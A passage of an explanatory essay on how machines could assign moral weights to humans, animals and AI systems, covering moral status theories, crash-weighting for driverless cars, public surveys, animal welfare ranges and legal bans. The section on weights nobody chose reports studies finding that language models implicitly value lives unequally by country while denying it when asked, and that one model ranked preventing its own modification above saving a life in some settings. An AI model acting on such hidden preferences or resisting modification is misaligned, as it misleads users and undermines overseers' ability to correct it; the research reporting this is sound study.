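Some philosophers accept the conclusion. They can still explain why killing an adult is usually worse than killing a bird, since an adult has more to lose. But that reasoning does not put a dying infant ahead of a dog with similar interests, which many people find intolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing account fully justifies the common view of infants, disabled people and animals.

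A designer can give every human being the same basic weight without settling what makes humans full moral patients. There are good practical reasons to weight everyone equally in this way. Being human is a simple criterion that is hard to misread. If status depended on tested ability, somebody would have to set the pass mark, and vulnerable people with full status could fall below it by mistake. A vehicle with half a second to act also cannot measure anyone's rationality.

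### Several grounds at once

In *Moral Status* (1997), Warren rejected the search for a single ground of moral status and defended several principles that apply together. One forbids cruelty to sentient beings, a second gives moral agents full and equal basic rights, and a third gives extra status to animals that live in communities with people. A guide dog falls under the first and third of these, much as two weighting rules fit it in the running example.

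On Warren's view, a being's status rises with the number and degree of its morally relevant properties until it reaches full moral status, after which further properties make no difference. Warren gave no numbers, but a crude numerical version might assign 0.3 for sentience, 0.5 for belonging to a human community and 1.0 for moral agency, with the total capped at 1.0. The guide dog and an infant would each get 0.8, and an adult would get 1.0 instead of 1.8. Warren avoids giving the infant the same status as the dog by adding a principle that gives sentient human beings the same basic rights as moral agents.

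The cap makes this different from plain addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a threshold conception, which applies the highest-weight rule to status. If one ground gives a being a certain status, a second ground that would give it the same status or a lower one adds nothing. On a scalar conception, a being with two grounds can have a higher status than a being with only one of them, as under a combination rule.

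Lovering criticizes Warren's reasons for the cap, including the practical reason that few people could hope to live well without the rights that come with full and equal status. He objects that this conflicts with Warren's own definition, on which a being with moral status matters in its own right and not merely because protecting it benefits others. He also argues that anybody could use the same reasoning. If human flourishing can justify giving full status to human adults, a racist could say that the flourishing of white people justifies giving it only to them.

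Lovering considers defending Warren by giving intrinsic properties strict priority over practical aims. Black and white adults are equally moral agents, so no practical aim could then lower the status of either group. This seems to deal with the racist, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with Warren's definition. Her practical argument is safer as an argument about moral weights. A designer can cap the weights because a society with equal rights works better, without claiming that this is why people matter.

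### AI systems and uncertain patients

The five grounds also lead to different conclusions about artificial intelligence. A chatbot is neither human nor alive, it may or may not be sentient, and many people have something like a social relationship with one. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that nobody can verify consciousness in a computer system, and that an ethical framework that requires such proof will exclude every AI system by design. They do not claim that current systems are conscious. They propose grading moral consideration by the relationships a system enters into, and requiring impact assessments for products such as AI companions.

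Much of their evidence concerns harm to people. They cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that changes to the personality of Replika, a companion app, caused measurable harm to users' mental health. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who identified six kinds of harmful behaviour by companion systems in 35,390 conversation excerpts. These findings are a strong reason to list the users as affected parties, but much weaker evidence that the app is a moral patient, because a person can grieve for something that feels nothing.

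Research on AI systems has not settled the matter. Pasandi and Pasandi report that in 2023 Butlin and colleagues compared AI systems with the leading scientific theories of consciousness and concluded that no system at the time met the criteria, though future ones plausibly could. The approach depends on which theory is right, and scientists disagree about that.

A machine can treat this uncertainty like its uncertainty about the unidentified shape on the road, and multiply a being's weight by the probability that it is a moral patient. Suppose a designer thinks there is an 80% chance that fish are sentient, and would give a sentient fish a weight of 0.2. The fish's expected weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its proper weight is either 0.2 or 0, so 0.16 is a compromise rather than a slightly lower status than other animals have, and it should change with the evidence.

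A precautionary rule might instead give full weight to any being with at least a 10% chance of being a patient and ignore the rest. The fish would then have its full weight of 0.2, and an insect with a 5% chance would have none. This rule is simpler and avoids disputes over whether the chance is 60% or 80%, but a tiny change in an estimate near the cut-off can decide whether a being counts at all.

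Expected weights are hard to use when a very large number of beings each have a very small chance of being patients. If each chatbot session had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a patient with a weight of 1.0, and deleting it would cause a harm of 1, then deleting 10,000 sessions would count as an expected harm of 10, more than any action in the running example. If the chance were one in a million, the expected harm would be 0.01. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart. The sessions are also alike, so if one of them is not a patient, probably none is. Protecting them would therefore very probably achieve nothing, with a small chance of preventing 10,000 harms.

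### Equal consideration and equal treatment

Once a being is on the list, the machine needs a weight for that being's interests. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, defends the equal consideration of interests, which means giving the same weight to the same interest whoever has it. He holds that how bad a pain is depends on its intensity and duration, not on the species of the being that feels it. Kagan calls the general view unitarianism because it gives all moral patients a single status.

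Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. If someone can save either a person or a mouse from drowning, unitarians can say she should save the person, who would lose deeper relationships, more knowledge and probably many more years. In the basic formula, they set *w* to 1 for both and put the whole difference into *h*. If the person would lose 50 units of welfare and the mouse 2, the person's death counts 25 times as much, even though both have the same status.

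McMahan describes three ways in which mental capacities can affect how bad suffering is. Severe pain prevents a person from working, thinking or enjoying company, so she loses more than an animal with fewer activities does. It can also damage the rest of her life, as childhood abuse often does. Finally, understanding can make pain less bad if the sufferer knows it will soon stop, or worse if she expects it to continue. All three effects should be counted in the harm size.

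Because of these differences, a unitarian might dispute the guide dog's harm of 5, which was supposed to be on the same scale as the harms to people. With every weight at 1.0, the vehicle would swerve right only if the harm to the dog were below 2. So unitarians could favour the child if they thought the dog's injury was much less bad for the dog than a harm of 5 would be, but they could not favour her just because she is human.

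The strength of a reason to help a being is poor evidence of its moral status. Singer and McMahan both think that death is much less bad for most animals than for most human adults, yet they disagree about whether status comes in degrees. To isolate status, one has to imagine a human and an animal with the same welfare at stake and ask whether it still matters which of them suffers.

### Kagan's hierarchy

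On Kagan's hierarchical view, a unit of welfare counts for more in a being with a higher status, and status depends on psychological capacities. If a person's welfare is multiplied by 1 and an animal's by 0.5, a loss of 10 units to the animal makes the outcome only 5 units worse. Kagan still regards the way people treat animals now as a moral horror. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that he expects a worked-out version of his view to require at least vegetarianism.

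McMahan suggests a similar multiplier, but his starts at 1 and goes up. He compares a person with an "unconnected individual", a being that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or plans. Suppose the being's suffering is –100 and the person's is –90. If the person's status doubles the reason to prevent her suffering, her suffering counts as –180 and preventing it takes priority. McMahan prefers multipliers above 1 because using a fraction makes it seem that an animal's suffering matters less than it is actually bad for the animal. This choice makes no difference in the basic formula, where only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. It would matter if a machine compared weighted harms with something unweighted, such as repair costs.

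Kagan's main case against unitarianism is the argument from distribution. It uses four principles about who should have what: that inequality is bad, that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, that everybody should have enough, and that everybody should get what they deserve. Brouwer and van der Deijl set the argument out in seven steps, which amount to this:

1. Many animals have much lower welfare than people do, even if their lives go well for animals of their kind.
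2. If unitarianism and any of the four principles are true, this gap is a serious moral concern.
3. Morality then demands that people spend many resources on improving the lives of small animals.
4. That is deeply implausible.
5. So either unitarianism is false or all four principles are.
6. The principles are not false.
7. So unitarianism is false.

In Kagan's example, people would have to leave out expensive cheese for mice. Some invented numbers show how this could follow from the second principle, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose the moral value of a being's welfare is the square root of its level, so that each extra unit matters less the better off the being is. A mouse has a welfare of 4 and a person has 49. Cheese worth $10 would raise the mouse to 5, adding √5 − √4 ≈ 0.24 to moral value. Spending the same money on the person would raise her to 51, adding about 0.14.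 Under prioritarianism, the mouse should therefore get the cheese, even though the person would gain twice as much welfare.

A status multiplier reverses this. If the mouse's gain counts for a tenth as much, it adds 0.024 and the money goes to the person. Kagan thinks his hierarchy keeps the distributive principles while removing their unacceptable demands.

Brouwer and van der Deijl reject the third step. They suggest spending the $10 on a malaria net, which might benefit a person far more than cheese could benefit a mouse. If the net raised the person's welfare from 49 to 64, it would add 8 − 7 = 1, about four times the value of the cheese, even with no difference in status. People also know little about how to improve a wild mouse's life, and cheese might disturb its habitat. Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that this reply is less helpful to someone who holds that everybody should have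 enough. In some cases the mouse would still take priority, so unitarians have to accept a few of the demands that Kagan finds absurd. Kagan once defended consequentialism, the view that people must always bring about the best outcome, against the complaint that it is too demanding. Brouwer and van der Deijl also object that Kagan's view counts the same capacities twice, once in the welfare at stake and once in status.

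Kagan also relies on a direct intuition. When a person and an animal have the same welfare at stake, he is inclined to think it better to help the person. But intuitions about this are unreliable. People notice happiness and intelligence more easily in other humans, and they would have to change their diets and much of their economy if animals counted equally. They may also favour the person for reasons unrelated to status, such as knowing better how to help her. Rounding the animal's status up is a difficult way to correct for this bias, because the bias would also affect judgements about how far to round.

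Kagan argues for a hierarchy but does not say how much more a person counts than a dog. If he is right, a designer has a reason to use different weights, but his book gives no way to choose between 0.3 and 0.5 for the dog. In the running example, that choice decides whether the vehicle hits the child.

McMahan is drawn to both sides. He recalls the pain of kidney stones, which filled his mind so completely that a dog could have had almost the same experience. If a stranger could relieve either him or a dog in the same pain, but not both, and tossed a coin to decide, McMahan could complain that humans owe each other some loyalty, or that he was losing more because of the pain. He doubts that he could honestly complain that his status was higher than the dog's.

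McMahan's intuitions about killing are different. He imagines a 20-year-old who needs an organ within twelve hours. Surgeons could get it by killing either a young pig with ten good years ahead or a terminally ill man who has a few days left and refuses to donate. The pig has more to lose, but McMahan thinks they should kill the pig. He is inclined to believe that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's equal suffering, and that moral status makes a much greater difference to killing.

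If that is right, each party needs more than one weight. The dog might need a weight near 1 for pain and a much lower one for death. The formula also has a problem with killing. McMahan points out that the law and most people treat murder as equally serious whether the victim is 30 or 50, although the younger victim loses many more years. A machine that multiplied each death by the years lost would rank the two murders very differently. That may be sensible for choosing whom to rescue, but not for judging how wrong it would be to kill.

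### Degrees and thresholds

"A higher degree of moral status" can mean stronger protection of the same interests, as when a child's interest in avoiding pain counts for more than a mouse's. It can also mean protection of more interests. For example, someone might think it is wrong to cause a chicken pain but not to kill it painlessly, while a person has a claim against both.

A moral weight expresses only the first meaning. To express the second, a designer has to change the harm measure, for example by counting pain but not loss of life for chickens. If one being has more protected interests and another has stronger protection for the few it has, there may be no answer to which has the higher status, and no single number would represent both meanings.

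The other difficulty is keeping persons equal. Reasoning, self-awareness and the other capacities that supposedly raise humans above animals all vary between people. If moral status rises steadily with such a capacity, cleverer people have a higher status than others, which few people accept. The usual solution is to give every being above a certain threshold the same full status. Kagan reaches a similar result by arguing that people cannot manage fine distinctions in everyday decisions, so in practice there should be only about four to six levels of status, with all ordinary persons on the same one.

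*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that there is no principled place to put this threshold. Wherever someone puts it, a being just below it differs only slightly from a being just above it. Many philosophers reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall people, and that this vagueness is harmless. But a vague zone also has edges, and a being just inside them differs only slightly from one just outside. Vagueness is also harder to tolerate when a lot depends on the result.

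Choosing a property that a being either has or lacks does not help either. Physics explains why water turns from liquid to ice at 0°C, even though temperature varies continuously, but no similar law fixes how much memory and foresight a being needs to count as autonomous.

The paper concludes that thresholds are unavoidable but should mark only moderate changes in status. In one of its examples, the threshold is at 5 on a scale of some status-giving property. A dolphin at 4 has a status of 4, while a three-year-old child at 6 has a status of 10. A harm of 2 to the child then counts as much as a harm of 5 to the dolphin, although the child and the dolphin are close together on the scale and nobody can justify putting the threshold exactly between them.

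If the child's status were 6 instead and all persons were equal, an adult's status would also be 6, and her interests would count only one and a half times as much as the dolphin's. If the adult kept a status of 10, she would outrank the child. The paper argues that persons cannot consistently be considered both equal to one another and far superior to all animals, and it rejects the claim that they are far superior. The argument would be weaker if even the least capable person were far more capable than any animal, but the species overlap in their capacities. Someone who bases equality on being human, and not on a capacity that varies, can avoid the conclusion but has to defend using species membership as the basis.

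Large jumps in weight also make a machine's classification errors more serious. Mistaking a child for an animal removes 70% of her weighted harm if animals have a weight of 0.3, but only 20% if they have a weight of 0.8. This difference is no reason to think that animals have a higher status.

### Weights that depend on who is deciding

So far the weights have depended on what a being is like. The passenger's extra 0.2 in the running example depends instead on her being in this particular vehicle. She has no higher status than the child, and the owner of another car would have no reason to favour her.

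The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the difference with a parent who has two reasons not to kill his child. The child's moral status gives everybody a reason not to kill her, and being her parent gives him a second reason that applies only to him. Reasons that come from contracts and promises are also separate from moral status. A vehicle's manufacturer or operator may have promised to protect its passengers, and this is probably the best argument for giving passengers' interests extra weight.

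The guide dog's weight of 0.8 fits neither kind. It depends on the dog's relation to its owner, so it isn't intrinsic to the dog, but the same reason for applying it holds for every vehicle that meets the dog. A registry can therefore store such a weight once for all machines, unlike the passenger's weight, which she loses when she steps out and another vehicle approaches.

Suppose two cars from different manufacturers can coordinate before a crash, and must choose between a harm of 4 to the passenger in the first car and a harm of 4.5 to the passenger in the second. With equal weights, both would choose the smaller harm. If each car gives its own passenger a weight of 1.2, the first car scores the harms at 4.8 and 4.5, so it would choose the harm to the second passenger. The second car scores them at 4.0 and 5.4, so it would choose the harm to the first. Both cars use the same estimates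 of harm and moral status, so better sensors or a better theory of moral status would not resolve the conflict.

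## Where do the weights in existing systems come from?

Each car in that example multiplies harm to its own passenger by 1.2 because somebody chose that number. Designers can choose weights themselves, learn them from cases people have already judged, or ask the public. Trained language models can also contain weights that nobody chose, and some researchers try to estimate weights for animals from scientific evidence.

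### Choosing weights by feel or learning them from cases

The amateur ethics calculator described earlier breaks each action down into gains and losses from a fixed list. Arson, for example, destroys property, violates the owner's rights, and may injure or kill someone. Each item has a weight, and the calculator looks for the action with the highest expected long-term value. Its designer set the weights by feel and wanted rights to have a high weight, so that a powerful AI would not violate them on a massive scale for the greater good.

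The designer had not yet worked out the value of a human life, but expected it to have eight components. They include the person's intrinsic value and positive experiences, but also earning potential, attractiveness and the ability to have children. Many people would reject some of these components, but the method is unlikely to reveal that disagreement, because the designer checks the results against the same intuitions that produced the weights. One reader suggested comparing the results with the damages civil courts award for different harms. That would be an independent check, although courts usually compensate lost earnings and so tend to award more for injuring a well-paid person. The designer did not expect the first version to agree with the courts.

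Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, use a program to estimate the weights from cases with known answers. In their model, a reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, and it has a default weight. Other facts can amplify, weaken or cancel a reason. For each action, the program adds up the final weights of the reasons in favour and subtracts those of the reasons against. The action with the highest total is permissible, and if several tie, all of them are.

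In their example, a man has promised his mother to eat a piece of cake, but his hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and his own pleasure each give him a reason of weight 2 to eat it. The niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her, and her theft of a toy that morning (3) is a reason not to. She regrets the theft, which reduces the weight of that reason from 3 to 1, and his mother releases him from the promise, which cancels it. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so he should give it to her. If his mother had not released him, both actions would have scored 4 and either would have been permissible.

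The weighting rules in the running example can work as amplifiers of the reason not to hit the child. Suppose this reason has a default weight of 3, and that being a vulnerable road user amplifies it by 0.5 and being a child by 0.4. Alcaraz and his co-authors define four functions for calculating the final weight. The multiplicative function gives 3 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 6.3. Two mixed functions add the amplifiers first, which gives 3 × 1.9 = 5.7, and the additive function gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.9. All four are combination rules, since none uses only the largest amplifier.

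The program finds the default weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with ten sets of weights and counts how many training cases each set gets right. It then keeps the better sets, mixes some of them, changes a few weights at random and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. The researchers trained it on 200 cases and tested it on another 300. It gave the right answer in about 90% of the new cases with 50 reasons and modifiers, and in more than 80% with 100. Accuracy barely fell when each training case had a 40% chance of having its answer replaced with a random one.

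Alcaraz and colleagues generated these cases at random and calculated the "right" answers from weights that they hid from the algorithm, so no person judged any of the cases. The 90% accuracy therefore shows that the algorithm can reproduce the verdicts of a known set of weights, not that it agrees with human moral judgement. When they set every weight to 2.5, the program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the function. Much of the accuracy comes from information about which facts count for or against which actions, which a person has to supply.

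Weights may be wrong even when they produce the right answers. In the cake example, any weight above 1 for the niece's hunger leads to the same decision, so a designer cannot learn from this case whether the weight should be 1.5 or 5. A machine that learned its weights from such cases could make a serious mistake in a new case where the difference mattered.

### Asking the public

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected human judgements about driverless cars. According to *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), participants faced 13 scenarios with an unavoidable accident and chose who should die. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether people were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions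 from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern group, which includes many Latin American countries. People in the Southern group also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. A manufacturer that took its weights from these results would have to decide whether a car should change them when it crosses a border. The participants were volunteers who found the website, and many were young, male and university-educated, so even the national results may not represent each country's population well.

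Turning these results into weights is also hard. Overall, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones, so people chose the young about three-quarters of the time. This measures how often people preferred the young, but not how much more weight they gave them. If every participant thought that a child's life counted 1% more than an adult's, they would all save the child when everything else was equal. The difference would then be 1.0, the maximum, even though the correct weight would be only 1.01.

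In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) put survey results into a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and software looks for the best set of swaps. The researchers asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission, which made eight possible profiles.

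The researchers converted the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

P(A over B) = *s*ᴬ / (*s*ᴬ + *s*ᴮ)

Here *s* is a patient's score. If 80% of people choose A, then A's score is four times B's. The young patient who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy came first, and the old patient who drank heavily and had had cancer came last. Scoring whole profiles avoids having to decide how to combine a weight for age with a weight for drinking. But the number of profiles doubles with each two-valued feature, so ten such features would make 1,024 profiles.

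The Bradley–Terry scores have the same problem as the Moral Machine results, since they treat agreement among respondents as strength of preference. The researchers limited the effect of this problem by using the scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the scores only if several sets of swaps reach that number. A patient with a low score can therefore miss out on a kidney, but the scores never reduce the total number of transplants.

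Designers often turn to the public because they do not want to impose their own moral views. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that pooling people's judgements still leaves somebody with moral decisions to make: whose judgements to collect, how to elicit them and how to combine them. In the kidney study, for example, people could give weight to drinking only because the researchers had included it in the profiles. A survey that asked about the number of dependent children would have produced different weights.

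The method of combining facts matters even when everyone agrees on the facts and on whether each one counts for or against an option. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a platform deciding whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Censoring it protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and gives the public access to it, but raises concerns about the child's dignity. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

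Baum and Slavkovik do not reject public input, but they want designers to justify the procedure openly and keep it open to revision. They also think some decisions should remain with individuals. If someone wants her own phone to block nude images, letting a survey of other users decide what is acceptable would violate her autonomy. This reasoning is harder to apply to a car, because a passenger who chose the weights would also be choosing for everyone on the road.

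### Weights that nobody chose

A language model learns from text and then from further training, and nobody has to enter a weight for anyone's life. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models nevertheless make choices that imply weights. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would not seem to prefer either outcome.

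They then looked for utilities, or numerical values of outcomes, that would best explain the choices. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one choice to another, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Equal averages give a probability of 50%. If the averages differ by the square root in the formula, the probability is 84%. Larger models made more consistent choices, which fitted the formula better.

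To find exchange rates between lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives as well as the country. For each country they fitted a curve of the form U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. Suppose the curve is 2 ln *N* + 3 for Japan and 2 ln *N* − 1.6 for the United States (the numbers are invented). One Japanese life then has a utility of 3, as do about ten American lives, since 2 ln 10 − 1.6 ≈ 3. They found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its choices also put lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The same model may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

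Varying the number of lives measures the strength of a preference better than the Moral Machine's percentages do. A model that chooses one Japanese life over nine American lives has more than a slight preference. But the logarithmic curve does not fit the basic formula, in which 20 equal deaths count twice as much as 10. On the curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds only as much utility as going from one to two. A designer therefore could not simply copy an exchange rate of ten to one into a machine as a weight.

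The more serious problem is that the rates depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions and animals saved. They asked each question both on its own and as part of a writing task (a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script). The models could reason briefly before answering.

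The order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 out of a possible 1. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. In a separate test of how one model ranked countries, changing the task had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question had one in only 10%.

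The effect of the setting differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the outcomes about human life in almost the same order in every setting, while Qwen's order changed far more, with a correlation of only 0.42 between its two least similar settings. But Claude ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of the seven regions in school essays, for two in video scripts and for none in the other settings.

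Some of the largest changes in the exchange rates may be artefacts. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one utility by another, so a small shift in a utility close to zero can produce an enormous ratio. This matters less for the median than for the extreme cases. They also leave open whether the model's preferences change with the task or only its prediction of what the user expects. Either explanation is a problem for anyone trying to infer a fixed set of weights from a language model, because a model that advises a hospital might apply different weights from those measured in a test.

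Mazeika and his co-authors propose retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. They tested this with simulated citizens whose profiles were drawn from US census data, and the retraining reduced the model's political bias. An assembly of simulated Americans would be an odd choice for setting weights on lives in different countries. Choosing who sits in the assembly is one of the moral decisions that Baum and Slavkovik say designers cannot avoid.

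### Estimating animals' weights from science

Animals cannot answer surveys, and what people say about them may reflect familiarity more than facts about the animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, instead used biological and behavioural evidence to estimate the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a given time. If a pig's range is half of a human's, the pig's most intense pleasures and pains are about half as intense as a human's.

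Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so researchers at Rethink Priorities reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits that might be related to it, such as complex decision-making and emotional richness. They combined several ways of scoring these traits in a computer simulation, adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than others, and multiplied the results by the probability that each species is sentient. The table gives some of the results from their *Welfare Range Estimates*, with the human range set at 1.

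| Species | Median | From the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The uncertainty is too large for the medians to settle many close decisions. The highest figure for pigs is about 200 times the lowest. Dogs are not among the 11 species, but suppose a designer used the pig figures for the guide dog and gave every person a weight of 1.0. Swerving right would score about 1.0 with the lowest figure, 3.6 with the median and 6.2 with the highest. Hitting the child scores 3.0, so the vehicle would hit the dog if the designer used the lowest figure and the child if the designer used either of the other two.

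This calculation makes sense only if the dog's harm of 5 is measured on the dog's own scale. Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with an assumed range of 0.1 for chickens. If moving a hen out of a cage improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range, the yearly benefit is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the difference between a neutral human life and one in full health. But in the running example, the dog's harm is already on the same scale as the human harms, so multiplying it by a welfare range would count the dog's smaller range twice.

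A welfare range also differs from a weight for moral status. Rethink Priorities assumes unitarianism, so its figures cover only how much welfare each species can gain or lose. Someone who agrees with Kagan would need to multiply them by a separate weight for status. In a background paper from 2020, Rethink Priorities calls the product "status-adjusted welfare" and suggests it as a common unit for people who disagree about status.

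The estimates also assume that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting this assumption might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. It considers it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but kept this result because it had no non-arbitrary way to correct it. The method records most traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders until better research exists. A designer who enters 0.515 in a registry can easily lose that warning, along with the percentiles.

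### Features that may not set a weight

Machines perhaps should not use some weights, even if they are measured well. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One rule prohibits distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by any personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine.

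The best argument for the ban is that people have equal dignity, and that a state should not approve machines that rank its citizens by value. Prejudice also influences judgements about which people matter more, as the preference of Moral Machine participants for people of high social status suggests. The argument against the ban is that some features seem relevant to what a person stands to lose. A child who dies usually loses more years of life than a 70-year-old does, and a machine that ignores this treats the two losses as equal.

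Germany put a version of the rule into law in 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with autonomous driving functions to give human life the highest priority when they cannot avoid all damage. If every option endangers someone's life, they must not weight lives by personal characteristics. A 2022 European Union regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. At least when lives are at stake, these laws would exclude the age and gender weights that Evans and colleagues allow in their formula.

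In the running example, the commission's rule would remove the child's weight of 1.4. This would change nothing under the highest-weight rule, because the vehicle already uses her other weight, 1.5. If the vehicle multiplied the weights, her combined weight would fall from 2.1 to 1.5 and her weighted harm from 6.3 to 4.5.

It is less clear whether the weight of 1.5 could stay. Riding a bicycle is an activity, not a personal feature, so a weight that applies to every cyclist seems acceptable. But if the designer chose 1.5 partly because children have small and fragile bodies, the weight depends on physical constitution, which the rule also covers. Without either weight, the child's weighted harm would be 3.0.

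The passenger's extra weight depends on where she is sitting, so the ban on personal features does not cover it. The European rule about people outside the vehicle would probably cover it if lives were at stake, because multiplying only the passenger's harm by 1.2 gives her priority over a pedestrian in the same danger.

A ban on weights is also easy to get around. A designer could delete the child's weight of 1.4 and raise her harm size from 3 to 4.2, on the grounds that she has more years ahead of her, and the score would be the same. Using age to predict the severity of an injury is more defensible, because the same impact may break a child's bones and only bruise an adult. A regulator would therefore have to inspect how the vehicle estimates harm as well as its list of weights, and decide whether predicting a worse injury from a person's age counts as distinguishing between victims by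 age.

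## What counts as double counting?

If a designer raises the child's harm size to 4.2 because of the child's age but forgets to delete the child's weight of 1.4, the weighted harm becomes 1.4 × 4.2 = 5.88. This is clearly double counting, because the child's age has raised the score twice. Many cases are harder to judge, since one fact can support an action in two different ways, and two facts that always occur together can still be separate reasons.

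### A definition and a test

People often picture a decision as a pair of scales, with the reasons for an action in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. The picture works only if each reason adds its own weight. Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, discuss many cases in which reasons seem not to add up this way.

One of their examples is a dog called Pearl. Giving Pearl a treat would make her happy, which is a reason to do it. It would also make her very happy, make a sentient creature happy, and make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday. Someone justifying the treat could sensibly cite any one of these facts. But if Pearl's cholesterol were a slightly stronger reason against the treat than her happiness is for it, adding that she is sentient and that today is Tuesday would not justify giving it to her.

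Maguire and Snedegar explain this by distinguishing load-bearing reasons, which contribute weight of their own, from derivative reasons, which are reasons only because of their connection to a load-bearing one. In Pearl's case, the load-bearing reason might be that the treat would make her happy, and the other facts are derivative and add no weight. A utilitarian who does not care whose happiness it is might instead pick the fact that the treat would make a sentient creature happy, but there would still be only one load-bearing reason.

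A total double counts when it includes the weight of the same load-bearing reason more than once. A single fact can therefore affect the total twice without double counting, if it supports two load-bearing reasons. In another of Maguire and Snedegar's examples, someone could go to the shop and buy doughnuts, which she and her mother would both enjoy. The fact that she can buy doughnuts there is correctly counted twice because it supports two separate reasons to go. If her mother phones to say that she doesn't want one after all, one reason disappears and the other remains.

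The phone call suggests a test for any two grounds, which is to imagine removing one while the other stays fixed. If nothing of moral importance changes, the removed ground adds no weight of its own. The table applies the test to three cases from Maguire and Snedegar, in which someone can press a button that dispenses two vaccines. The vaccines always work, and having both does Bill no extra good or harm if they protect against the same disease.

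| What the button does | What changes without the second vaccine | Load-bearing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Bill two vaccines against one disease | Nothing | One |
| Gives one vaccine to Bill and one to Bob | Bob can catch the disease | Two |
| Gives Bill vaccines against two diseases | Bill can catch the second disease | Two |

A programmer has to apply the test to one ground at a time. If two vaccines protect Bill against the same disease, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both leaves him unprotected. A program that checked each vaccine against the original list and deleted every one that made no difference would delete both. It should delete one and then check the other against the shorter list.

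The test also separates overlap from correlation. An injury to a working guide dog almost always harms its owner too, so the two losses would be highly correlated in any set of accident records. They are still two losses, because if the dog had retired the day before, its broken leg would hurt just as much, but its owner would not lose its help.

Sometimes the weights of reasons also can't simply be added because the reasons affect each other. Maguire and Snedegar give the example of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat is a reason not to go and so is rain, but rain makes the heat more bearable, so the two together may be a weaker reason to stay at home than either alone. Adding their separate weights would give the wrong total, even though neither reason merely repeats the other.

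It is hard to write general rules that always give the right number of reasons. Maguire and Snedegar consider the principle that preventing the suffering of a sentient being is a reason to act. This is too coarse, because vaccinating Bill and vaccinating Bob both fall under it and so would count as one reason. Applying the principle separately to each individual solves that problem, but still counts protecting Bill from two diseases as one reason. Principles can also be too fine. A theory with one principle about pleasure and another about pleasure on Tuesdays would count Tuesday's pleasures twice.

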